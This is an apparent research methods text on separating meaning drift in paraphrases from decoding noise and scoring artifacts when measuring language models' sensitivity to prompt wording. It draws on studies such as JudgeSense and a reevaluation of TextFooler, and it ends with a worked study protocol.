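Suppose a researcher rewords "Translate this question into French" as "Answer this question in French". A model that translates the question under the first wording and answers it under the second has followed both instructions correctly. The apparent task shift is an artifact of the paraphrase, which changed the task. This is easy to notice when the two instructions are side by side, but an experiment with thousands of paraphrases gives only a rate of changed responses, and the researcher has to work out how much of that rate bad paraphrases could explain.

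### How many of the changes are artifacts?

Let $q$ be the share of paraphrases that are invalid, $d$ the chance that an invalid paraphrase changes the response, and $s$ the chance that a valid one does. The observed rate of change is

$$r = (1-q)s + qd.$$

If $q$ is 5%, $d$ is 80% and $s$ is 4%, valid paraphrases contribute 3.8 percentage points to the observed rate and invalid ones contribute 4.0. The total of 7.8% is almost twice the true sensitivity, and about half of the observed changes are artifacts even though 95% of the paraphrases are valid. An error rate of 5% is not pessimistic, given the validity rates in the previous section.

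The table keeps $q$ and $d$ the same and varies the model's true sensitivity.

| True sensitivity ($s$) | Observed rate of change ($r$) | Share of changes that are artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 81% |
| 4% | 7.8% | 51% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 30% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 12% |

Artifacts matter most when a model is nearly insensitive to wording. As models become more stable, researchers need better paraphrases to measure their remaining sensitivity.

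Researchers often have an estimate of $q$ from a human review but don't know $d$. They can still put limits on $s$, because $d$ must lie between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{r-q}{1-q} \le s \le \frac{r}{1-q}.$$

If 5% of the paraphrases are invalid, an observed task-shift rate of 7.8% means the true sensitivity is between 2.9% and 8.2%, and an observed rate of 40% means it is between 36.8% and 42.1%. A few invalid paraphrases can therefore account for much of a small effect but not for a large one.

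The value of $d$ also depends on the model. A model that follows instructions closely will usually respond to a changed requirement, so it has a high $d$. Suppose a careful model has $s$ = 3% and $d$ = 90%, while a careless one has $s$ = 5% and $d$ = 30%. With 5% invalid paraphrases, the careful model's responses change 7.4% of the time and the careless model's change 6.3% of the time. The careless model looks more stable, although it is more sensitive to wording.

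### Why worst-case scores suffer most

Many experiments use several paraphrases of each item. In the earlier example with five paraphrases, each with an independent 5% chance of being invalid, 23% of items had at least one invalid paraphrase. With ten paraphrases, the share is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. This barely affects the rate averaged over all the paraphrases, which is still 7.8% in the first example. But if the researcher calls an item unstable whenever any of its ten paraphrases changes the response, about 56% of items would look unstable, compared with 34% if every paraphrase were valid.

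Those figures assume that real changes are spread evenly over the items, but the changes probably cluster on a few fragile ones. In the extreme case, 4% of items change under every valid rewording and the rest never do. The correct worst-case rate is then 4%, but the observed rate is about 36% because bad paraphrases also make a third of the stable items look fragile.

Invalid paraphrases could lower the worst-prompt scores of Cao and colleagues, which take the lowest score among the wordings of each query. Llama-2-70b-chat had a worst score of 0.094 and an average of 0.292. Suppose each of a query's ten rewordings had a 5% chance of being invalid, and invalid rewordings always scored zero. Then about 40% of queries would include at least one invalid rewording and have a worst score of zero. With only valid wordings, the model's worst score would be about 0.157. That is a sizeable correction,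 but most of the gap between the worst score and the average would remain.

### The withdrawn version of JudgeSense

The first version of JudgeSense had five templates for judging whether a response was factually correct, one of which reversed the meanings of YES and NO. Bellibatlu and colleagues knew about the reversal but kept the template because people who reword prompts in practice don't always agree on what YES should mean.

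As calculated earlier, if a benchmark uses five templates equally and one of them is bad, a perfect judge will seem to contradict itself on 40% of pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested nine judges on 125 factuality pairs, and the judges agreed with themselves on about 60% of them.

They had also asked GPT-4o-mini whether the two prompts in each pair were equivalent, and it rejected six of the 125 pairs. On the remaining 119, eight of the nine judges each gave inconsistent verdicts almost exactly 37% of the time. This is what one would expect if 50 pairs had included the reversed template and GPT-4o-mini had rejected only six of them, since the 44 left would be 37.0% of 119. Once Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for the reversal, those eight judges were consistent on every pair. In the formula, $q$ was 37%, $d$ was 100% and $s$ was zero, so the whole effect was an artifact.

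The ninth judge, a Mistral model, looked the most consistent before the correction, with agreement of 0.714, but was the least consistent after it, at 0.882. It probably sometimes answered the reversed template as though it were an ordinary one, and the uncorrected scoring counted those mistakes as consistency.

Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn these data, so the figures are useful only as an illustration of the artifact. The one inference they kept is that a flip rate that doesn't vary with the model is a property of the benchmark. This is a good rule of thumb, though models trained on similar text could share a real weakness. Here, a shared weakness is very unlikely because the observed rate matches the number of reversed pairs.

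The early version also had the opposite problem. On two tasks that asked for a choice between A and B, eight judges answered A every time, so their perfect consistency scores didn't measure how they handled a change of wording.

### What the rebuilt version checks

For the new version, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote twenty templates, five for each of four tasks, and audited them for four properties:

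- **Label set:** both templates in a pair must ask for the same set of answers.
- **Polarity:** no template may reverse what an answer means.
- **Vocabulary:** each template must name the quality it asks about, such as coherence.
- **Non-triviality:** the two wordings must not be near-duplicates.

The polarity check would have caught the reversed template, but a check on the label set alone would have missed it because its allowed answers were also YES and NO.

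In the new version, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't use a language model to certify that the templates are equivalent, because they consider that kind of check circular. Their benchmark tests whether models treat equivalent wordings alike, and a model's judgment of which wordings are equivalent depends on that same ability. GPT-4o-mini, which vetted the pairs in the first version, was also one of the nine judges being tested.

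The audit can't show that a competent reader would understand two templates as the same question, which is why Bellibatlu and colleagues call equivalence an assumption. For example, two templates that differed only in asking for "accurate" or "completely accurate" statements could pass all four checks. The actual templates look more likely to be equivalent. The least certain are those that ask which response is "better", "stronger" or "of higher quality", since someone could find a forceful answer stronger without thinking it better.

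Templates can also differ in how strictly they specify the answer format. According to the audit, two of the templates for comparing passages don't require a single-letter answer. On that task, 33% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses were unreadable in one half of the comparison and 12% in the other. Much of its apparent inconsistency came from this difference, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count the result as evidence about wording.

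Even equivalent templates can produce an artifact if they are assigned to items badly. An early build of the new version alternated between correct and incorrect answers and also assigned pairs of templates in rotation. The two patterns matched, so an item's correct answer could be predicted from its templates. A judge that always gave the same answer would have seemed to do much better with some templates than with others. Bellibatlu and colleagues found this by asking what a program with no understanding of the task could score, and they now assign templates at random while balancing the correct answers.

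### What happens when the check becomes stricter?

Another way to estimate the size of the artifact is to tighten the equivalence check and measure how much of the effect remains. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* by testing BERT with TextFooler, a word-substitution program like those in the previous section.

Some of TextFooler's successful attacks were plainly artifacts of the paraphrase. In one film review, it changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the new wording.

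Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning. The ratings averaged 3.28, closest to "not sure" and below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers proposed. They then built a stricter version of TextFooler with the same search method. It raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the passages around them, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The researchers chose the two similarity thresholds by testing them on people.

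| Texts | Successful attacks, original / stricter (%) | Meaning rating, original / stricter |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 / 13.9 | 3.41 / 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 / 5.3 | 3.05 / 3.94 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6 / 10.6 | 3.37 / 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs (entailment) | 94.5 / 7.2 | Not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs (entailment) | 95.1 / 14.8 | Not rated |

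The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are relatively robust to this kind of attack when it has to preserve meaning and grammar.

However, a strict threshold also blocks good synonyms, which leaves the program fewer words to try, so not all of the drop comes from removing artifacts. The word-similarity rule lowered the attack success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing the rule about whole passages raised it to 22.9% and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. Nobody checked whether the blocked attacks were valid, so it is unknown how many were.

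Some of the surviving attacks show real sensitivity. When the program changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", BERT changed its label from negative to positive, even though the advice to skip the film is equally clear in both versions.

A loose check can also distort comparisons between methods. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier program, GeneticAttack, but this advantage came from accepting worse synonyms. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same constraints on film-review sentences, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

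### Why model rankings can survive bad paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues found a case in which bad paraphrases did hardly any harm. They ranked models using all their generated templates, removed the ones that their annotator had rejected (about 10% for LMENTRY and 16% for BIG-bench Hard), and ranked the models again. They did this with three scores for each model:

- The maximum is the model's accuracy with its best template.
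- The average is its mean accuracy over all templates.
- The combined score is high when the maximum is high and the average is close to it.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models keeps its order and −1 if every pair swaps. Tau ranged from 0.948, for the combined score on LMENTRY, to 0.991, for the maximum on BIG-bench Hard. The 16 models tested on LMENTRY form 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.948 means that only about three pairs per task swapped. They left out one task whose rankings did change, mostly because of an error in its scoring script. They conclude that researchers who use these scores may not need to check the paraphrases by hand.

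To see why this works for an average, suppose 10% of templates are invalid and every model scores 5% on them. A model that scores 60% on the valid templates then averages 54.5%, and one that scores 50% averages 45.5%. Both averages are too low, but the models stay in the same order. The maximum is even safer, because a model will rarely score best on a template that describes the wrong task.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a model's minimum score across templates, which Mizrahi and colleagues didn't test. They generated about 240 templates per LMENTRY task, of which about 24 were invalid. A model's lowest score would often come from an invalid template, and for many models it would be close to zero.

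Their result also depends on the models and the filter. The models ranged from 80 million to 15 billion parameters, so many were far apart in ability, and a small bias is less likely to reorder such models than closely matched ones. Under the annotator's loose criteria, templates that dropped a requirement would have remained in both sets. The comparison therefore shows only that removing the obvious failures made little difference, and subtle changes in meaning could still have affected both rankings.

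The early version of JudgeSense shows how bad paraphrase pairs can distort a ranking. These pairs made up 37% of the comparisons, and the judges responded to them differently. The judge that seems to have missed the reversal in these pairs gained an advantage over those that followed it.

A claim about one pair of templates depends on whether those two are equivalent, and averaging over many templates doesn't change that. For example, Falcon-7B's accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.19 when "does not contain the letter" became "does not have the letter". The two templates seem to ask for the same thing, so the drop appears to show sensitivity to wording. If one of them had asked for something else, that claim would be false, even if the other 240 templates were good paraphrases.

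A researcher who picks an unchecked LMENTRY template at random has about a 10% chance of getting an invalid one. The risk is higher if the researcher chose a pair of templates because it produced a dramatic difference, since invalid templates produce such differences more often than valid ones.

### What happens when researchers keep only the failures?

As the previous section showed, selecting paraphrases because a model failed on them raises the share that are invalid. Among paraphrases that changed a response, that share is $qd/r$, or 51% in the first example. A validity rate measured on the full set therefore does not apply to the paraphrases the researcher kept.

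Choi (2025) built the benchmark in *RoParQ* by a related method. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded about 31,600 multiple-choice questions, giving three wordings per question including the original. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then answered every wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi called a wording "perfectly correct" if the model got all eight right, and kept a question only if one or two of its three wordings met that standard. This left 10,274 questions, about a third of the total.

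Choi doesn't report directly checking whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. His evidence for their quality is that Llama scored similarly on all three wordings before the selection. On general knowledge it scored 78.5% on the originals, 77.0% on Gemini's paraphrases and 79.2% on Claude's. On mathematics the scores were 59.7%, 53.8% and 58.2%. The general-knowledge scores make a very high rate of paraphrasing errors unlikely, but the six-point drop on Gemini's mathematics paraphrases could come from sensitivity to wording or from altered problems. If an altered problem always led to a wrong answer, altering 10% of the problems would be enough to explain the drop.

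We can also use Choi's figures to roughly estimate how much the selection matters. Suppose 5% of the general-knowledge questions had one paraphrase that changed the correct answer, and Llama therefore failed on it. Llama was perfect on the original version of 65% of questions, and any of these with a bad paraphrase would be certain to enter the benchmark. They would make up 3.2% of the full set and, since Choi kept only 24% of the general-knowledge questions, at least 13% of the benchmark.

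The same calculation for mathematics gives a minimum of about 5%, so the invalid share may not have increased. Llama was perfect on only 38% of the original mathematics questions, so bad paraphrases had fewer chances to create an inconsistency. Choi kept 39% of the questions. Selection raises the invalid share only if bad paraphrases are more likely than good ones to be selected.

Requiring a model to be right for all eight orders of the options can also create an inconsistency that the wording didn't cause. A model with a 90% chance of being right for each order gets all eight right only 43% of the time. If the results for the three wordings were independent, about 74% of such questions would enter the benchmark, even though the model handles every wording equally well.

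Selection also complicates comparisons between models. Choi gives each model a consistency score, which is higher when the model's accuracy varies less across the three wordings. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest score of ten models on both parts of the benchmark. On mathematics it scored 1.92, below Mistral-7B's 2.73, although Llama got 74% of the answers right and Mistral only 34%. But Choi had chosen the questions because Llama was inconsistent on them, so part of its low score comes from the selection.

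Choi then trained three small models to restate a question and check their answer against the paraphrase. Llama's score on general knowledge rose from 2.19 to 2.63, while Mistral's rose by 0.19 and a small Qwen model's by 0.07. The training may well have helped, but some of Llama's larger gain could come from how the questions were selected. Choi had picked questions that Llama answered inconsistently, so almost any change to Llama would alter some of its answers.

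Yu and colleagues select for failures even more directly, since they trained their paraphrasing model to cause errors. Students checked a sample of all the paraphrases, including those that caused no error, so their 83% acceptance rate doesn't show what share of the failures are artifacts. To find that out, people would have to check a sample of the failures.

Wrongly accepted paraphrases have a larger effect when Yu and colleagues count a question as failed if any of five paraphrases leads to a wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5's error rate rises from 6.2% with one paraphrase to 14.6% with five. If the judge wrongly accepts 4.5% of paraphrases, as its gap from the students suggests, about 21% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase among the five. In principle, these bad paraphrases could account for GPT-5's entire 14.6% error rate, but not for the 87% error rate of the much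 smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

There is also evidence that most of the weaker models' failures are real. Yu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3, with no special training, to paraphrase the same questions in difficult wordings. The judge accepted 97.7% of its paraphrases and 87.5% of the trained model's, yet DeepSeek-V3's paraphrases caused more errors in Qwen2.5-7B (50.8% against 45.5%). If the errors came mainly from changed meanings, the paraphrases with the higher acceptance rate should have caused fewer errors. The comparison slightly favors DeepSeek-V3, because it was also the judge.

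Each of these models was tested only on questions it had answered correctly in their original wording, so rewording could lower its score but never raise it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly under half of its valid wordings. The question enters the test only if the original is one of those wordings, and about half of its paraphrases will then count as failures, even if they are no harder than the original. The model's answers do depend on wording in that case, but the error rate overstates how much rewording lowers accuracy.

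Many questions seem to be like this. In a separate test that included questions whether or not the model got the original right, Qwen3-8B correctly answered 21.2% of the trained model's paraphrases of simple factual questions. It got at least one paraphrase right for 38.3% of the questions, but all of them right for only 6.1%.

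## How can an experiment separate meaning drift from other causes of a changed response?

Decoding noise, the scoring method and meaning drift can each be mistaken for sensitivity to wording. Each needs its own control, and controlling for one can make another harder to notice.

### Running the identical prompt again

To control for decoding noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item to a judge four times, twice with one template and twice with the reworded one. They measure how often the verdicts match across the two wordings and how often they match when the prompt is identical, then subtract:

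$$\Delta = A_{\text{across}} - A_{\text{repeat}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means that rewording the prompt costs more agreement than simply running it again.

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rated the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating every time the prompt was identical, but only 66.8% of the time when the wording changed, so $\Delta$ is 0.668 − 1.000 = −0.332. Its rating changed on 83 summaries, with no sign that noise caused any of the changes.

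DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ratings matched on 61.6% of summaries across wordings and on 67.0% when the prompt was identical. The difference, $\Delta$ = −0.054, has a 95% interval that includes zero, so the low match rate across wordings is not clear evidence that rewording changed the ratings.

Agreement across wordings is hard to interpret unless we know how often runs with the same wording agree. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) uses a model to label work tasks as exposed to automation or not. Three rewordings of its prompt left 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the labels unchanged. The 84.3% would be worrying if identical runs agreed on 99% of labels, but not if they agreed on only 85%.

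The table shows the average difference for each task in JudgeSense, leaving out judges whose repeat agreement on that task was below 0.90.

| Task | Judges | Average $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Say whether a statement is factually correct | 24 | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | 20 | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 24 | −0.034 |

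Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a difference below 0.02 as too small to matter, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so the analysis doesn't count them as independent evidence. With that adjustment, the effects for coherence and factual correctness clearly exceed 0.02, but the other two estimates are too imprecise to tell whether those effects do.

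Much of the effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average difference shrank to −0.074.

Repeat runs don't control for meaning drift, because runs of the same paraphrase can agree closely even if its meaning has drifted from the original. But drift is unlikely to explain the coherence results, because all five coherence templates define 1 as "incoherent" and 5 as "very coherent" and limit the response to a number.

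### Why a noisy model can look insensitive to wording

Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that a judge gives verdict $k$ under the two wordings of an item. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability $\sum_k p_k q_k$. Two runs with the same wording agree with probability $\sum_k p_k^2$ or $\sum_k q_k^2$, depending on the wording. Subtracting the average of these last two gives

$$\Delta = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

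Suppose a judge's probability of answering YES varies evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and a rewording lowers it by 10 percentage points on each. If the judge always gives its more probable answer, the verdict flips only on the 10% of items where the probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, so $\Delta$ is about −0.10. If the judge instead picks answers at random according to its probabilities, $\Delta$ is only about $-\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1^2+0.1^2) = -0.01$. The second judge looks ten times less sensitive, even though the rewording shifted its probabilities by the same amount.

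The noisy judge in this example would also agree with itself on only about two-thirds of identical runs, which is a reason not to trust its small $\Delta$. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore report results with a repeat agreement below 0.90 but don't interpret them. This excludes 11 of 98 judge-task combinations from interpretation, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash's coherence ratings.

They adopted the rule of excluding noisy judges after a pilot in which a wrongly set decoding parameter lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The rule also makes their largest result larger. They report a coherence average of −0.181 without the noisy judges and −0.158 with them.

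The same judge can look more or less sensitive to rewording depending on how researchers run it. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then inside agent software, which sent the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured effect of rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, even though the judge had become less consistent on both measures.

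Researchers who have to use a noisy setting can run each wording many times and compare how often each answer appears. The baseline for agreement should come from repeats of both wordings. Suppose a judge answers YES 60% of the time under the original wording and always under the new one. The two wordings agree 60% of the time, while repeats of the original agree only 52% of the time. With only that baseline, rewording would seem to increase agreement by 8 percentage points. Repeats of the new wording always agree, so the average baseline is 76%, and rewording actually reduces agreement by 16 points.

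### Checking the scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. They scored the answers with the benchmarks' usual rules and again with the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

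For multiple-choice questions, the usual rule was likelihood scoring, which counts the answer option the model considers most probable as its answer, rather than reading a written response. This method can fail when the template requires a different form of answer. One of the 12 templates requires the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so a model following this template may give a low probability to every bare letter.

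The table shows how consistent the models' ranking was across templates, measured by the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the ranking is the same under every template. It also shows the results of a check in which three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions marked the same under all 12 templates |
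|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

On the first three benchmarks, the correlations cover the same four models, so they can change a lot if just two models swap places. Even so, the rankings became much more consistent when a model judge scored the answers. On MATH, the usual scoring was already good because it recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and switching to a judge made almost no difference.

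Rigid scoring doesn't explain everything, though. The students found that 27% of all the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. Hua and colleagues regard this as minimal variation, and a small effect per template could produce it. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing whether an answer was right, about 27% of questions would change at least once. But a stable average doesn't mean stable answers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across templates, yet 14% of the questions that the students checked changed. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for that accuracy, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

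GPT-4o wrote the templates, and some of them change the request. One combines the instruction to "determine the right response" with a question about which answer the model prefers. Another describes each passage as part of a mystery or thriller, whatever the story is. Several also require different answer formats, so they aren't equivalent if the format is part of the request. The model judge ignores the format, which suits a study of the tested model's knowledge but not of whether it follows instructions.

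A model judge can also introduce variation. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded its own ARC-Challenge answers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Checking a sample with another judge takes little work. The judge's prompt should stay the same for every wording.

For tasks with a few fixed labels, a more flexible program may be enough. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* accepts forms such as "1", "hyp 1" and "first" for the label "hyp1". The program treats a response that contains both labels as invalid.

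Refusals need their own category. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 24.7% of requests to compare passages from a collection about COVID-19. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate that counting these refusals as badly formatted answers would have raised the format failure rate to 41.7%, from 22.4% among the requests the model attempted. Dropping refusals without reporting them is also misleading, because rewording a request can affect whether a model answers.

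### When a label turns into prose

Rewording can also cause a model to write an explanation when the task calls for a single label. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, studied this in five small models at temperature zero. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts, changing the words or the sentence structure or expanding the content. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, only about 22% of responses to the variants contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng say the other 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers, but this figure may include some ordinary mistakes, because the two percentages leave no room for responses that gave a wrong but allowed label.

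This can be a scoring problem or a failure to follow the instruction, depending on the prompt and the response. Suppose the original instruction is "Is this review positive or negative? Answer with one word."

- If the rewording keeps "Answer with one word" and the model writes a paragraph, the model has failed to follow the instruction, even if the paragraph gives the right answer.
- If the rewording drops that sentence, a paragraph is acceptable. The paraphrase changed the request, and scoring the response by the original rule is a mistake.
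- If the experiment is only about whether the model can classify reviews, a paragraph that clearly says "positive" should count as that answer under either wording.

Liu and Meng check whether models keep "the format the original task asked for". This check is fair only if the variant also specifies that format. A failure rate of 78% is high enough to suspect that some variants made the request less clear.

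*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) measures a model's decision separately from the format of its answer. Eight open models sorted 4,000 news items into four categories and had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Each model ran three times on an original prompt and three paraphrases. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

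| Prompt | Responses with valid JSON | Same category as under the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | n/a |
| Paraphrase 1 | 31.2% | 94.1% |
| Paraphrase 2 | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Paraphrase 3 | 30.9% | 95.3% |

Noise can't explain the loss of valid JSON, because the original prompt produced valid JSON in all three runs for 98.4% of items. The model almost always chose the same category, so a program that accepted only valid JSON would have greatly exaggerated the change in the model's decisions.

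However, the paraphrases aren't quite equivalent. The original prompt requires one field, "trigger_terms", to be a list of three items. Paraphrase 2 also calls it a list, but paraphrases 1 and 3 require only that it contain three phrases. Those are the two paraphrases under which Qwen produced malformed JSON. In the example Maiti and Chowdhury give, Qwen wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make them a list.

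Meaning drift therefore probably explains part of the result, but not all of it. All three paraphrases still ask for JSON, so the example response, which isn't valid JSON, fails all of them. Llama-3-8B also shows a different pattern, with valid JSON in 27.8% of responses to paraphrase 2, which mentions a list, and 96.0% of responses to paraphrase 3, which doesn't. The limit of 150 tokens (words or parts of words) per response may also have cut off some answers. Adding "list" to paraphrases 1 and 3 and rerunning them would show how much the omission mattered.

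Reporting the share of invalid responses for each wording helps to separate changed decisions from formatting failures. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) uses this measure to study the effect of adding more worked examples to a prompt. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell by half while every response remained a valid label, so its decisions had changed. In two other models, invalid responses rose to between 90% and 98%, so at least part of their loss of accuracy came from formatting failures.

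### Checking the pairs before the model answers

It is best to check for meaning drift before anyone knows how the tested models respond. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* does this for ProtectionBench, its set of questions about whether to attend first to a living creature or an object. Two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, judged whether the paraphrases kept the same meaning and constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. Neither model saw the other's verdicts.

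The researchers excluded a rewording if either judge rejected it on any criterion or gave an invalid verdict. They didn't repair rejected rewordings, and they didn't use the tested models' answers in the selection. This left 262 of 285 rewordings. The researchers then read 50 of them and found no changes in meaning, though by the earlier calculation that result is compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

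Ignoring the tested models' answers avoids the selection effects described earlier. But the check has a small weakness because GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the four models tested on the rewordings.

Across the four models, the change in how often a model chose the living creature first ranged from −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. For one model, Jev 1.13, the rate fell from 78.6% to 73.0%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −22.3 to +9.8 points, so the true effect could be large. These figures are also averages, so they could hide opposite changes on different questions.

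### Deliberate changes and human answers

A small change after rewording means more if the model's responses change a lot when the meaning does. ProtectionBench includes ten questions in which the living creature faces the greater danger, such as a cat falling from a high balcony while a cup falls into a padded box. Kimi K3 chose the creature first in 17% of responses to the main questions and in every response to these ten. Its answers clearly depended on what the questions described, yet rewording the main questions changed the 17% average by only about one percentage point.

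Deliberate changes also help to correct an estimate of sensitivity for bad paraphrases. The formula in the previous section, $r=(1-q)s+qd$, can be rearranged as

$$s=\frac{r-qd}{1-q}.$$

If responses change on 12% of pairs, reviewers judge 5% of the pairs invalid, and deliberately changed instructions alter 80% of responses, then $s$ is (0.12 − 0.05 × 0.80)/0.95, or 8.4%. Like planted errors, deliberate changes should be as subtle as real mistakes. Replacing "summarise" with "translate", for example, will alter almost every response and make $d$ too high.

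Collecting human answers to both wordings, as Subasic and colleagues did, can reveal a change in meaning that reviewers missed. Suppose a summary contains one trivial error. If 17 of 20 people answer yes to "Is this summary accurate?" but only 5 of 20 others answer yes to "Is this summary completely accurate?", the second question sets a stricter standard, and a model that switches from yes to no may be right both times. Using different people for each wording prevents them from repeating an earlier answer from memory.

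The method isn't perfect, because people are sensitive to wording too. In ProtectionBench, four people answered every original question and always chose the object first. Asking other people the reworded questions would have been a useful further check.

### Reviewing changed and unchanged pairs blind

After the experiment, a researcher can check for drift in the pairs on which the response changed, since drift there would most distort the results. A reviewer who knows that the response changed will look harder for differences in meaning and will probably find more. To keep the review fair, the researcher can mix these pairs with similar ones on which the response stayed the same, and hide the responses from the reviewer.

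Suppose responses changed on 120 of 1,000 pairs. Reviewers read all 120, mixed with 120 unchanged pairs that match them in task and in how much the wording changed. They reject 42 of the changed pairs (35%) and 6 of the unchanged ones (5%). If the 5% holds for all 880 unchanged pairs, 44 of them are invalid, for a total of 86 invalid pairs. Responses changed on 78 of the 914 valid pairs, or 8.5%, compared with 12% before the correction, so drift explains a substantial part of the effect but not most of it.

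If the reviewers had rejected 5% of each group, drift would explain little. Matching can make the sample of unchanged pairs unrepresentative, in which case the researcher should do the calculation separately for each task and then combine the results. The 8.5% still includes decoding noise, so the researcher should also compare it with the rate of change on identical prompts.

Reviewers will disagree about some pairs. The researcher should decide what counts as doubtful before seeing the responses, then report the results with and without the doubtful pairs. An effect that appears only in the doubtful pairs is weak evidence of wording sensitivity.

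### A worked protocol for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model follows "Summarise the passage in one sentence without giving any numbers" equally well when the instruction is reworded. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. **Write down the requirements.** The response must summarise the passage, be one sentence long and contain no numbers. The researcher decides that "forty" counts as a number, and that refusals will form a separate category.
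2. **Collect the rewordings.** A person writes three and a model that isn't being tested writes three, all directly from the original.
3. **Review them.** Two people see each pair of instructions, along with some planted errors. They try to think of a response that would satisfy one instruction and not the other. They accept four rewordings and reject one that drops the limit of one sentence. They disagree about "Summarise the passage in one sentence and leave out all figures", because "figures" could mean only digits. The researcher marks that one as doubtful.
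4. **Add a deliberate change.** The researcher writes "Summarise the passage in one sentence, including its most important number."
5. **Run every wording twice.** There are seven instructions, counting the original, and 100 passages that all contain numbers, so the model produces 1,400 responses. The settings stay the same throughout.
6. **Score the responses.** A program applies the original rule to all of them, and the researcher reads a sample of passes and failures under each wording.
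7. **Review the changes blind.** A new reviewer sees pairs of instructions with the passage inserted, including cases where the score changed and cases where it didn't, and doesn't see the responses.

The table shows how often the pass or fail result matched.

| Compared with the original | Agreement across wordings | Average repeat agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four accepted rewordings (average) | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.06 |
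| Doubtful rewording ("figures") | 0.78 | 0.96 | −0.18 |
| Deliberately changed instruction | 0.08 | 0.98 | −0.90 |

The deliberate change shows that the model's output depends on what the instruction says about numbers. The accepted rewordings lower agreement by 6 points beyond noise, which is some evidence of wording sensitivity. Including the doubtful rewording would increase the average drop to 8.4 points. When the researcher reads the failures under that rewording, most contain number words such as "forty", which "leave out all figures" arguably allows. The 6-point estimate is therefore better.

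To calculate the uncertainty, the researcher should resample whole passages, because responses to the same passage aren't independent. The result applies only to these four rewordings. Testing another 1,000 passages would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't show how the model responds to a fifth rewording.

To let others audit the pairs, the researcher should publish:

- the full text of every instruction, including the rejected ones, with who or what wrote it and any prompt used to generate it
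- the question the reviewers answered, what they knew about the study, their individual votes and how many planted errors they caught
- every response, with the passage, wording, run number, model version and settings
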